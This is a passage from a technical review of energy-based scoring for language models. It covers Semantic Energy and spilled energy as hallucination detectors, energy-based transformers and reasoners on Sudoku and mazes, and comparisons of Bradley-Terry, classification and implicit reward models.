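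### Semantic Energy when every sample agrees

Semantic entropy is a common way to estimate whether a language model knows an answer. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. High entropy means the answers differ in meaning. If all five answers to the pens problem had been the wrong answer 27, the entropy would have been zero, the same as for five correct answers.

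Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use logits to address this case. They take the negative of the logit for each token the model generated and average these values over each answer. They then sum the averages within a group and divide by the total number of samples. The result is the group's share of the samples multiplied by its average logit, with the sign reversed, so a lower value means a larger group, higher logits or both.

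The experiments tested Qwen3 8B and ERNIE 21B on two sets of factual questions, the Chinese CSQA and the English TriviaQA. The table gives each uncertainty score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers, in percent. The last two columns cover only questions where all the samples agreed.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, samples agree | Correct when samples agree |
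|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 85.9 |

On CSQA, 44% of Qwen's unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic Energy detects such errors only modestly well, with an AUROC of 59% to 67%. The paper's headline gain of over 13 points is the average improvement over semantic entropy on questions with unanimous answers. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is 50% by definition and almost any informative signal would beat it.

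Ma and colleagues compare their method only with semantic entropy. A more useful control would keep their formula and replace each logit with the token's log-probability. For a token with logit ℓ,

log p = ℓ + F

where F is the free energy of the logits at that step. The comparison would therefore isolate what the free energy contributes. Their ablation instead removes the grouping by meaning, which makes the results clearly worse, but the same grouping would work with log-probabilities.

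Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the language model's probabilities, but it can change how the formula ranks answers. Suppose all the answers to one question agree and have an average logit of 18, while for another question 80% agree, with an average of 24. The energies are −18 and −19.2, so the second answer looks more reliable. Adding 20 to every logit changes them to −38 and −35.2, and now the first looks more reliable. Among unanimous answers, a uniform shift doesn't affect the ranking, and only shifts that vary with the text could change it.

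To justify using logits, Ma and colleagues assume that the true partition function, a sum over everything that could come next in the real world, is the same at every position. This amounts to assuming that logits from different contexts have a common zero point. They concede that cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this, and that logits behave like energies only because of initialisation and regularisation. (They say that the loss ignores the logits' scale, but it ignores only a shift. Doubling every logit would change the probabilities.)

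### Spilled energy between consecutive tokens

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare numbers from two consecutive steps. At step i, the model reads the text so far and chooses token xᵢ, which has logit ℓᵢ. If Fᵢ is the free energy at that step, then

p(xᵢ | earlier text) = exp(ℓᵢ) / exp(−Fᵢ)

The chain rule of probability writes the same quantity as another fraction:

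p(xᵢ | earlier text) = p(text up to and including xᵢ) / p(text before xᵢ)

Minut and colleagues match the two fractions term by term. They read exp(ℓᵢ) as the unnormalised probability of the text up to and including xᵢ. At the next step this same text is the "earlier text", so its unnormalised probability is exp(−Fᵢ₊₁). If both numbers measure the same thing, ℓᵢ should equal −Fᵢ₊₁. The spilled energy is the mismatch:

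Δᵢ = ℓᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁

The paper writes this definition in two forms with opposite signs, and this is the second. Since ℓᵢ = log p(xᵢ | earlier text) − Fᵢ, it can also be written as

Δᵢ = log p(xᵢ | earlier text) + (Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ)

The spill therefore combines the token's log-probability with the change in free energy from one step to the next. An error can show up in the first term because the model gave the token a low probability, or in the second because the overall level of the logits changed after the token.

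Here is a made-up answer of two tokens and an end marker. The last column shows the effect of adding 10 to all the logits at the second step.

| Token | Logit ℓ | Free energy F at this step | Log-probability | F at the next step | Spill | Spill after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| Second | 3.5 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| End marker | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
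| Sum | | | −1.6 | | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The shift leaves every probability unchanged but increases the spills of both tokens at least fivefold, so a nonzero spill doesn't mean the model has violated the chain rule. The softmax fixes only the ratio of numerator to denominator, and two equal fractions can have different numerators. Minut and colleagues prove that the numerator and denominator of one step share a partition function, but the argument works only if consecutive steps share one too.

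For a model to have zero spill everywhere, its free energy would have to rise by −log p(xᵢ | earlier text) at each token. Over 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, the general level of its logits would fall by 1,000, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to do this. Shifting the logits at each step could also give any language model, however bad, zero spill. The spill may still be a useful signal, but only experiments can show this.

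### Nine benchmarks and six models

In their first experiment, Minut and colleagues made wrong answers by adding random offsets to the correct sums of 13-digit numbers. Spilled energy separated correct answers from wrong ones better than plain logits did, even when the offset was between 1 and 10. This is easier than detecting a model's own mistakes, because the researchers inserted the wrong digits, and the model may have assigned them very low probability.

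The main tests used answers that the models wrote themselves, on nine datasets covering trivia, mathematics, film reviews, logical inference and pronouns. The method measures the spill only on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome". For open-ended questions, another language model found these tokens in 87% to 94% of the answers, and the team dropped the rest. For longer answers, the method takes the minimum or maximum spill over the tokens (pooling).

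The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine datasets. The probes are small classifiers that Orgad and colleagues trained on the language model's hidden states. "Free energy", which Minut and colleagues call marginal energy, is the value just after an answer token.

| Language model | Plain logit, max | Free energy, max | Free energy, min | Probes | Spilled energy, min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
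| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.6 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.4 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 77.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 62.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4B Instruct | 55.8 | 73.3 | 63.0 | not reported | 75.9 |
| Gemma 1B Instruct | 56.6 | 72.8 | 49.6 | not reported | 68.7 |

Spilled energy did best on four of the six models, and plain free energy on the other two. Asking the language model whether its answer was true did little better than chance, with averages between 51% and 56%.

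How spilled energy compares with probes depends on the probes' training data. With Llama 3 Instruct, probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on averaged about 61%, well below spilled energy. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, probes averaged 86% and beat spilled energy on five of the nine datasets, with the largest margin, 48 points, on film reviews. The probe column above mixes both cases. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone with labeled examples from the right task, while spilled energy may help when the task is unknown.

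The averages also include clear failures. On film reviews and both pronoun datasets, spilled energy scored between 43% and 61% with every model, where 50% is chance. It reached 99.97% on logical inference with the base version of Llama 3, which suggests that the wrong answers differed from the correct ones in some simple way, such as their format. Minut and colleagues also report false alarms on punctuation and at the start of sentences, where many different tokens could reasonably come next. Limiting the measurement to the answer tokens improved spilled energy by 24%, but plain logits by only 9%.

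The choice of pooling matters even more. Plain logits score 72.6% on base Llama 3 when pooled by the minimum instead of the maximum, ahead of spilled energy's 68.7%. The main comparison includes only the weaker, maximum-pooled logits, and the paper doesn't report minimum-pooled logits for the other models.

Choosing a pooling method also seems to involve choosing the direction of the score. On film reviews, where the answer is a single label, the minimum and maximum should be the same. Yet wherever the paper reports both, their AUROCs add up to exactly 100, as they would if one score were the reverse of the other. The paper uses the same setting for spilled energy across all models and datasets, which limits the advantage from this choice, but finding the setting that worked required labeled answers.

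Minut and colleagues don't compare spilled energy with semantic entropy or with the token's log-probability, which is the first term in the formula for spilled energy. Semantic entropy would be a strong competitor on factual questions, though it needs several samples per question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy beat two kinds of trained probe on all four measures, both on TriviaQA and on the biomedical BioASQ.

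### Every language model as a sequence-level energy

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the spilled energy a different meaning. They start from a model that scores whole texts and ask which next-token logits would produce the same distribution. If the score of a text is a sum of token scores r, the answer is

ℓᵢ = rᵢ − Fᵢ₊₁

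except for the end marker, whose logit is just its own r. The term −Fᵢ₊₁ sums up how good the possible continuations are, so each logit has to account for everything that could follow. Rearranging gives rᵢ = ℓᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁, which is exactly the spilled energy. In this framework the spill is a token's contribution to the score of the whole text, and it has no reason to be zero.

Adding up the token scores cancels all the free energies except the first:

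the sum of rᵢ = log p(y | x) − F(x)

In the made-up answer above, this is −1.6 + 3.0 = 1.4, with or without the shift. The sequence-level energy is therefore −log p(y | x) plus a term that is constant for a given prompt. Its partition function over all texts, which is normally infeasible to compute, is exp(−F(x)), computed from the logits at the first step.

Computing the energy from a language model takes little computation, but converting an energy back into a language model is infeasible because it requires a sum over every continuation. Training on example texts avoids that sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best next-token model and the best sequence-level model reach the same loss and represent the same distribution. They confirm this on tiny synthetic languages, where they could compute the partition function exactly, and the two loss curves stayed close throughout training.

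This energy ranks finished answers to a prompt by the language model's own log-probability, so it adds no new information for choosing between them. If the model gives 27 a higher probability than 12 in the pens problem, the energy also ranks 27 above 12. Bakhtin and colleagues had already found such likelihoods nearly useless for detecting generated text. A verifier's energy is a different function because it is trained on labels that the language model's likelihood doesn't include.

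The result weakens one argument for energy-based models, that they can plan ahead because they score whole texts while language models only predict the next token. With unlimited capacity, a language model can represent the same distributions. But Blondel and colleagues assume functions that can take any value for any input, like an enormous lookup table, and they acknowledge that real networks may find one task harder than the other. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a few simple comparisons, while giving its first digit the right probability requires knowing which digits can lead to a valid solution. A separate scorer can also read the answer in both directions, though how much easier scoring is to learn remains an open question.

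### Whether the level of the logits carries information

Pairwise training leaves one unknown constant in the scores for each prompt, which cancels when comparing answers to that prompt. But a language model's logits have a separate unknown constant at each step. Two answers to the same prompt pass through different partial texts, so these constants can change which answer has the higher average logit, though they don't affect the log-probabilities.

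Minut and colleagues' results show how unreliable the raw level of free energy can be. On logical inference, free energy with maximum pooling has an AUROC of 90% for Llama 3 Instruct and 11% for base Llama 3. For Mistral, it is 18% for the instruct version and 96% for the base version. The signal is strong in all four cases, but its direction varies, and a user without labeled answers wouldn't know which direction applies. Spilled energy stays between 74% and 100% on the same tests, possibly because it uses a difference between free energies, so any constant shared by both steps cancels.

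Defenders of logits can reply, with good reason, that these constants aren't random. For one training example, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. These gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the output vectors w_k, provided that the model doesn't also use them to represent its input tokens. Random initialisation makes the average of these vectors small, and weight decay shrinks it further, so the average logit should stay close to zero in every context.

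That would explain why the level carries a signal, but it would also undermine the claim that the signal is missing from the probabilities. If the logits average exactly zero, taking the average of log p = ℓ + F over the whole vocabulary gives

F = the average of log p over the vocabulary

The free energy is then low when the model gives most tokens extremely small probabilities. Anyone with the full list of probabilities could compute it, whereas semantic entropy uses only the probabilities of the sampled answers. Developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, so the average may drift and this equation may hold only roughly for these models.

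Entropy-based methods also suggest that the overall level of the logits isn't essential. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the distribution of token entropies within one answer, which stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits. It reports that, across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten language models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that Semantic Energy needs a model's internal values, which many commercial services don't provide, and that errors a model repeats with confidence remain hard to detect.

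Training could also make the logits' overall level meaningful. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses the constant that softmax leaves free to define an energy and trains the language model with it, which improved results on two language tasks and one image task. An extra loss that forced every free energy to zero would remove the ambiguity, but each logit would then equal its log-probability and the level would carry no information.

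For existing models, a simple test would be to subtract the average logit at each step before computing Semantic Energy or spilled energy. If accuracy falls, the average logit carries useful information that the probabilities lack, and if accuracy stays the same, the probabilities already contained the useful information. The test needs only the logits that both methods already use.

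## Improving an answer by lowering its energy

An energy can rank finished answers and also show how to change one. Dai and Du treat choosing among samples, searching through partial solutions and refining a candidate as different ways to minimise the same energy.

### Gradient steps and single changes

The basic rule is gradient descent on the answer:

y := y − α × ∇E(x, y)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction of change in y that raises the energy fastest, so subtracting α∇E from y lowers the energy if the step size α is small enough. The network's weights stay fixed. The Energy-Based Reward Model applied the same update to a single reward value.

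Descent on text needs a workaround, because no token lies between 27 and 12. One option is to give 12 a weight of 0.4 and 27 a weight of 0.6, and feed the network the weighted average of their two vectors. If the energy falls by 2 for each unit of weight moved to 12, a step with α = 0.1 raises that weight to 0.6. At the end, the program picks the token with the most weight. A weakness of this method is that a network trained on real tokens has never processed such a mixture. Another option is to run the descent on a hidden state and decode the answer from it.

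Coordinate search avoids mixtures. It changes one part of the answer, recomputes the energy and keeps the change if the energy fell. It needs no gradient, but it can get stuck. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) gives the example of seating four guests according to a list of clues. The starting answer puts Ana and Dev in seat 2, Ben in seat 1 and Cleo in seat 3. The solution moves Ben to seat 4 and Dev to seat 1. Moving only Ben leaves two guests in seat 2, and moving only Dev puts two in seat 1, so the search may never keep either move.

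### Next-token prediction by descent

An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) makes every prediction by gradient descent on an energy. In the language version from *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025), the network takes as input the text so far and a guess at the distribution over the next token, and outputs a single energy. The guess starts as random noise, and two or three gradient steps adjust it to lower the energy. Training computes the usual cross-entropy between the final guess and the real next token, then backpropagates through all the steps, which requires second derivatives.

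This loss depends on the energy only through its gradient with respect to the guess. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the energy therefore doesn't change the loss, so EBT training, like pairwise training, leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Gladstone and colleagues report lower energies for predictable tokens such as "the" than for harder ones such as "fox", and interpret this as learned uncertainty. The pattern may be real, but the loss doesn't enforce it.

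According to the abstract, the energy-based transformer (EBT) has an "up to 35% higher scaling rate" than an ordinary transformer. The scaling rate is how fast perplexity falls as something else grows, and the 35% comes from growing the training data. The paper describes the advantage as slight for parameters and total computation. A model with a higher scaling rate can also do worse at the sizes tested. In one comparison with identical training set-ups, the EBT had a perplexity of 33.4 on its training corpus and the ordinary transformer 31.4. The EBT did better on three of four other datasets, including GSM8K (43.3 against 49.6), though models with such high perplexities are far from solving the problems in it.

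The models range from 6 million to 708 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The vocabulary table brings the largest to about 811 million, which explains the "800M" in the paper's text. But the batch sizes listed for the language runs stop at the 396-million-parameter model, so the language curves may stop there too. The prediction that EBTs would perform better at the scale of commercial models extrapolates to about 1,000 times as much data.

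Gladstone and colleagues also report that extra computation improves language performance by 29% more for the EBT than for the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer makes one pass per token and can't use extra passes, so its gain is zero by design. The 29% is the EBT's largest improvement in perplexity over its own quick answer, on text unlike its training data. Larger language models use extra computation to write out their reasoning, but Gladstone and colleagues found that this didn't help models this small.

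The extra computation goes into taking more gradient steps and choosing the lowest-energy guess among several. In an ablation on bracket-matching puzzles, choosing among guesses helped only when the model was trained with random noise added to each step. With noise, more steps improved perplexity by 7.2%, and adding selection raised the improvement to 18.7%. Without noise, the figures were 17.2% and 17.0%. A likely reason is that training without noise shapes the energy only along direct paths to the answer. The difference in energy between two endpoints depends on the states between them, which such training rarely visits.

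Selection helped much less in an outside test. In *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) trained a 45-million-parameter EBT, generated eight candidate trajectories per document and kept the one with the lowest total energy. Perplexity fell from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02%, while averaging the eight predictions lowered it to 44.147. Gladstone and colleagues had reported gains of 10% to 14% from choosing among five guesses, but they chose separately for each token. Totaling the energy over roughly 220 tokens averages out most of the differences between trajectories. Zhao and Tang's test data also resembled their training data, and EBTs gain least in that case.

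*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scaled a related design to 1.03 billion parameters. Its network takes a single gradient step on a hidden state before predicting each token, and never uses the energy to compare answers. Trained on the same number of tokens, it predicted held-out text better than a GPT-style model on all three corpora. But the gradient step adds computation to every token, and the published equal-compute curves cover only the energy models. The natural control would be an ordinary transformer that uses as much computation per token.

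### Solving Sudoku with 1.8 million parameters

Puzzles give clearer evidence, since an answer is either right or wrong. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, built a network that solves them by descent on a hidden state. For Sudoku, it works as follows:

1. The state starts as random noise, with 256 numbers for each of the 81 cells.
2. A transformer with two blocks reads the state and the puzzle and computes an energy for each cell. Their sum is the energy of the state.
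3. The state takes 21 gradient steps, each with a little noise. This counts as one iteration.
4. Iterations continue until the gradient is small, up to a maximum of 64.
5. A linear layer converts the final state into digits.

When the program runs from several random starts, it keeps the answer with the lowest energy. Training used 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variations of each and took three hours on one GPU. The test set, Sudoku-Extreme, has 422,786 puzzles. The competing models below also apply the same layers repeatedly, but they learn the update directly instead of deriving it from an energy.

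| Model | Parameters | One sample | Several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7M | 87.4 | not reported |
| EqR | 5–7M | 93.0 | 99.8 (128 samples) |
| Looped Flows | 5–7M | 97.9 | 99.3 (5 samples) |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 1.8M | 99.4 | 99.9 (5 samples) |

The paper's headline claim is that the energy model needs 345 times less computation than EqR, the next-best model. Three savings multiply to give that factor. EqR's best result took 128 samples of 64 iterations each, or about 210 trillion operations per puzzle. The energy model used eight samples in this comparison, which reduces computation by a factor of 16. Each of its iterations takes half as much computation, and early stopping saves another factor of 10.8 by cutting the average number of iterations from 64 to 5.6.

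EqR had no stopping rule in this comparison, so it might have run more iterations than it needed. On mazes, Zhao and Tang stopped it after 7.6 iterations on average, using an energy they wrote by hand from the rules, and it still got 99.6% right. Looped Flows reached 99.3% with five samples, so its computation would also be much closer to the energy model's, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for it. The energy model's accuracy with a single sample is therefore more impressive than the factor of 345.

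The energy model's advantage is smaller on Maze-Hard, where it scored 87.4% with one sample and the best rival scored 87.0%. Under the benchmark's scoring, only one labeled path per maze is correct. If any shortest path counts as correct, the energy model's score rises to 94.1%.

In one of the most direct tests of the energy formulation, an ablation by Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a learned update and kept the rest of the model and training the same. Single-sample accuracy on Sudoku fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The result comes from one training run, and the gap probably overstates the benefit of the energy formulation, because the other settings suited descent, a gradient step does more computation than a learned update, and TRM reaches 87.4% with learned updates in a larger network of its own design. Still, it is hard to attribute the entire 39-point drop to tuning.

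Selection by energy matters less here because a short program can check completed Sudoku grids exactly and pick the correct one from a pool without a learned energy. On Sudoku, mazes and a mixed set of pencil puzzles, Zhao and Tang's hand-written energies selected a correct answer every time EqR's pool contained one.

### Searching an ordinary logit

"P(Yes)" tests whether a search needs a specially trained energy. Stambler shows a frozen language model a task and a complete proposed answer, then asks whether every part is correct. If z_yes and z_no are the logits for the tokens "Yes" and "No", the energy is

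E = −log P(Yes) = −log σ(z_yes − z_no)

The difference z_yes − z_no is an ordinary classifier's logit, and the energy falls whenever this difference rises. In the seating example, the starting answer has a P(Yes) of 0.14 and an energy of 1.97, while the solution has a P(Yes) of 0.80 and an energy of 0.22.

The search can get stuck when two guests must move together to lower the energy, so it measures how changes interact. It computes the energy after each single change, then after promising pairs of changes. If moving Ben alone raises the energy by 0.1 and moving Dev alone raises it by 0.2, but moving both lowers it by 1.75, the pair gets an interaction term of −1.75 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −2.05. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm, then looks for a combination of changes with a low total, and the language model scores that combination before the search accepts it. The example took 37 evaluations,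 while scoring every possible seating would have taken 256.

On 128 seating and grid puzzles, this search followed by random changes raised Qwen3.8-27B from 2 fully correct puzzles to 30, with about 217 evaluations each. Changing one blank at a time stopped at 8. Stambler also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a fixed list. These are the numbers of fully correct puzzles out of 47, with the search results averaged over three runs:

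| Model | No search | Random edits | Coordinated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux Instant | 10 | 18.3 | 35 |
| JEV | 9 | 16.7 | 31.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 9 | 16.3 | 26 |
| Clef | 2 | 2.7 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0.3 | 8 |

The random edits ran out of moves early. For StartLux, they used about 26 evaluations and the coordinated search used 201, so the table doesn't compare the two methods at an equal number of evaluations. A version of StartLux that writes out its reasoning solved 25 puzzles at 25.6 seconds each, while the search solved 35 at 12.9 seconds each. A program that tests the clues directly would solve these puzzles without a language model, and Stambler calls such a control essential wherever exact rules exist.

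So a search can use an ordinary logit, at least through discrete changes. Following the logit's gradient worked less well. Stambler represented each blank as a mixture of its options and moved the mixtures towards a higher P(Yes). The best gradient run solved 23 of the 128 puzzles after scoring up to 256 complete answers. At the starting answers, the gradient favoured the correct option for only 41% of the puzzle blanks. The frozen model was not trained on mixtures, so there is no reason to expect its logit to change sensibly as a mixture moves from one option to another. In separate unpublished work that Stambler mentions, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as an energy function reached 94.5% on 289 held-out puzzles with gradients and 75.1% without them.

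That suggests useful gradients come from training. One could train a classifier's logit s through the same descent by setting E = −s. Choosing between −s and −log σ(s) doesn't change which answer ranks first, but it can change what the search proposes. When s rises from 4 to 6, −s falls by 2 while −log σ(s) falls by only 0.016, and belief propagation adds up such differences. Stambler tested only −log σ(s).

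### Wrong answers with low energy

If one wrong answer in 1,000 gets a lower energy than the correct one, five independent samples will include such an answer 0.5% of the time, and 217 samples will include one 20% of the time. A search is even more likely to find one than independent sampling, because it moves towards low energy.

Stambler scored every possible answer to the smaller tasks, which shows how well a search would do if it always found the lowest-energy answer. On 51 small puzzles, Qwen's lowest-energy answer was correct only 21 times, so such a search would still fail on 30. On 68 short forms with multiple-choice blanks, it would get 33 right, while the best search tested stopped early and got 34.

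Learned energies can also be low for bad answers. Early in the training of energy-based transformers (EBTs), choosing the lowest-energy guess out of ten was sometimes worse than choosing it out of two, which Gladstone and colleagues attribute to bad guesses with low energy. The effect shrank with more training data. In Chen and colleagues' work on mazes, an early version of the energy function gave path cells negative values, so a long detour had a lower total energy than the shortest path. They fixed this by forcing each cell's energy to be positive.

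A more general remedy is to train on the states that the search visits. A reranker like EORM is trained only on answers written by language models, and a search soon reaches states outside that set. Energy-Based Reasoners are trained on the states they pass through as they lower the energy. Adding noise and varying the step size widens the range of these states, and the last seven steps of each block are trained towards the correct solution. If the descent heads towards a wrong grid, training changes the energy there.

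Chen and colleagues add a loss that penalizes the descent for converging on wrong answers. They measure r, the average relative change in the state over the last steps, and convert it into a probability σ((0.25 − r) / 0.05) that the descent has converged. An r of 0.10 gives 0.95, and an r of 0.40 gives 0.05. Binary cross-entropy trains this probability to match an ordinary outcome label, so the label supervises the state's movement instead of a score. Without this loss, Sudoku accuracy fell to 45.3%. Replacing it with a separate classifier head that decides when to stop gave 92.4%.

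Puzzles with several solutions need another change, because training towards one stored solution penalises the others. In N-Queens, the network completes a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. With training towards the stored solution, 65.4% of single samples were valid on the 8×8 board. Running two descents and training only the better one raised this to 72.2%. Also matching that descent's states to the nearest valid solution raised it to 100%. This last gain depends on extra labels, and accuracy was 90.7% with at most two known solutions per training board.

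Exploration reduces the errors that a search can exploit, but it requires a correct target for every training problem. It also isn't limited to energy-based models, since a team could search for answers that an ordinary verifier scores highly, label them using an answer key and retrain the verifier on them.

### From fixed blanks to free-form text

None of these three systems has been shown to improve a written solution or an essay by descent. The EBT results concern the next token, the Energy-Based Reasoner fills grids and graphs of known size, and "P(Yes)" chooses from listed options.

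The search space is much larger for free text than for the seating problem. Four guests and four seats allow 12 single changes, while a 40-token passage with the vocabulary that Deng and colleagues used allows about two million. A useful correction may also change the length of the text or alter every later step of a derivation. The search is also more likely to produce nonsense that has low energy, as the gradient-edited biography of the actor illustrates.

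Stambler cites two earlier methods that search over text. COLD Decoding takes noisy gradient steps on a continuous version of the text, and Mix and Match makes random edits and accepts or rejects them based on energy. Both aim to control properties of the text, which are easier to score than the correctness of a proof or calculation. For correctness, the important comparison is between editing one solution and using the same computation to draw more samples for best-of-N, with the same scorer in both cases.

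## Ordinary reward heads, probes and generative verifiers as the comparison

Most of the papers on energy-based models don't train an ordinary scorer on the same data as their energy model. Other researchers have tested changing only the loss, or only the part of the network that produces the score. Some other verifiers need less compute than EORM, and some need far more.

### Two losses in 12,000 runs

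*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* compares the Bradley-Terry loss with plain classification, using the same network and data for both:

1. Six language models each wrote ten answers per prompt for two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. The six were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations.
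2. An existing reward model scored the answers, and its scores counted as the truth. Simulated annotators compared pairs of answers and made more mistakes when the scores were close.
3. Gemma 2B turned each prompt and answer into an embedding.
4. A three-layer network learned to score the embeddings with one of the two losses.
5. The network picked one of 500 new answers to each test prompt, and the team measured how much this raised the true score.

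The classification version splits each pair into two examples, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains with binary cross-entropy. Every prompt has as many winners as losers, so learning how hard a prompt is doesn't lower the classifier's loss. With unlimited data, models trained with either loss would rank a prompt's answers identically.

In practice, classification generally did better, but the result depended on label noise. The simulated annotators were right with probability σ(β × the gap between the true scores), and the team varied β so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than classification's as errors increased. Its worse results at higher noise levels are odd, because the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with β times the true score as the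 reward, so the pairwise loss had the right statistical model at every noise level.

Classification also performed better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs, and improved more steadily as the dataset grew. That test used β = 1. If the score gaps are roughly normal, the stated error rates imply that about 29% of the labels were wrong, so the test doesn't show what happens with many clean labels.

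EORM's labels come from an answer key and contain few errors, so the low-noise results are the relevant ones. In those results, the pairwise loss that Jiang and colleagues chose for EORM performed better. This supports their choice only indirectly, because EORM's pairs contain a correct and a wrong solution rather than two answers of differing quality, and EORM trains its whole network, whereas this experiment kept the embeddings fixed.

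The team also tried classification with gradient-boosted decision trees. The trees' output can rank candidates, but it is constant over whole regions of the input, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't use it. A scorer can therefore work well for best-of-N selection without supporting the gradient-based search that energy-based models allow.

Pairing answers from different prompts, described earlier as a fix for the unknown constants, also improved the scorers. It helped most when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and little when they were the best and worst of ten. This is probably because answers to different prompts usually differ more in score, so annotators mislabel fewer pairs. The advantage would mostly disappear if the labels came from an answer key.

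The 12,000 runs took about 6,000 CPU-core hours in total, an average of half a core hour each. Testing an energy loss against cross-entropy this way takes little compute once the embeddings exist.

### A scalar head or the answer's own probabilities

A language model tuned on preferences already contains a reward, even without a scalar head. The earlier derivation gave the reward as β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so one can train the language model π directly with the implicit reward

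r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the implicit reward is β times the difference between two of the sequence-level energies that Blondel and colleagues derive from language models, apart from a constant for each prompt.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same pairs and the same loss. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the models.

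| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

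The scalar head copes much better with new wording. To see why, suppose that only the last layer learns. One gradient step on a training pair then changes the scalar head's reward for a new answer by

η × g × h·(h₊ − h₋)

Here h, h₊ and h₋ are the final hidden states of the new, the preferred and the rejected answer, η is the step size, and g is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ranking. The reward rises if h is more closely aligned with h₊ than with h₋. The new answer's words affect its reward only through h, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

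The implicit reward generalises differently from a scalar head even when answers are one token long. The logit of token k is u_k·h, where u_k is the token's output vector and h is the hidden state. The softmax denominator cancels in the difference between two rewards, so training on "good" against "bad" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The rewards of "great" and "awful" start at zero and change by the same amount, so the model never learns to prefer one of them. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in this setting, while a scalar head can rank them correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

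With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so making a word in the preferred answer more likely can make its synonyms less likely, and making a word in the rejected answer less likely can make its synonyms more likely. In one test, models learned to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. On paraphrases of these expressions, the scalar head was always right, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

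An older explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the scalar head's 98.0%, even though its language model couldn't produce any valid cycles. Their theory explains this result by showing that, to separate right from wrong answers by a margin δ, the model needs to raise the probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that factor is 20 and the original probability is one in a billion, the model will still almost never write the correct answer.

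They also trained heads on the hidden states of every token in the answer, and trained implicit rewards without π_ref. Neither change explained the gap, so the dependence on particular tokens is the best-supported cause.

A verifier can also prompt a language model to judge whether an answer is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score, as Stambler's search does. Razin and colleagues found that this score generalises like a scalar head. That makes sense, because the logit of "Yes" is a linear function of a hidden state computed after the whole answer. EORM and the distributional energy model also compute energies with a head on an encoder, so they should have the same advantage over implicit rewards, whether or not their output is called an energy.

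The scalar head does worse than the implicit reward in some cases. After training on chat, it trailed by ten points on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

### Distance from the average correct solution

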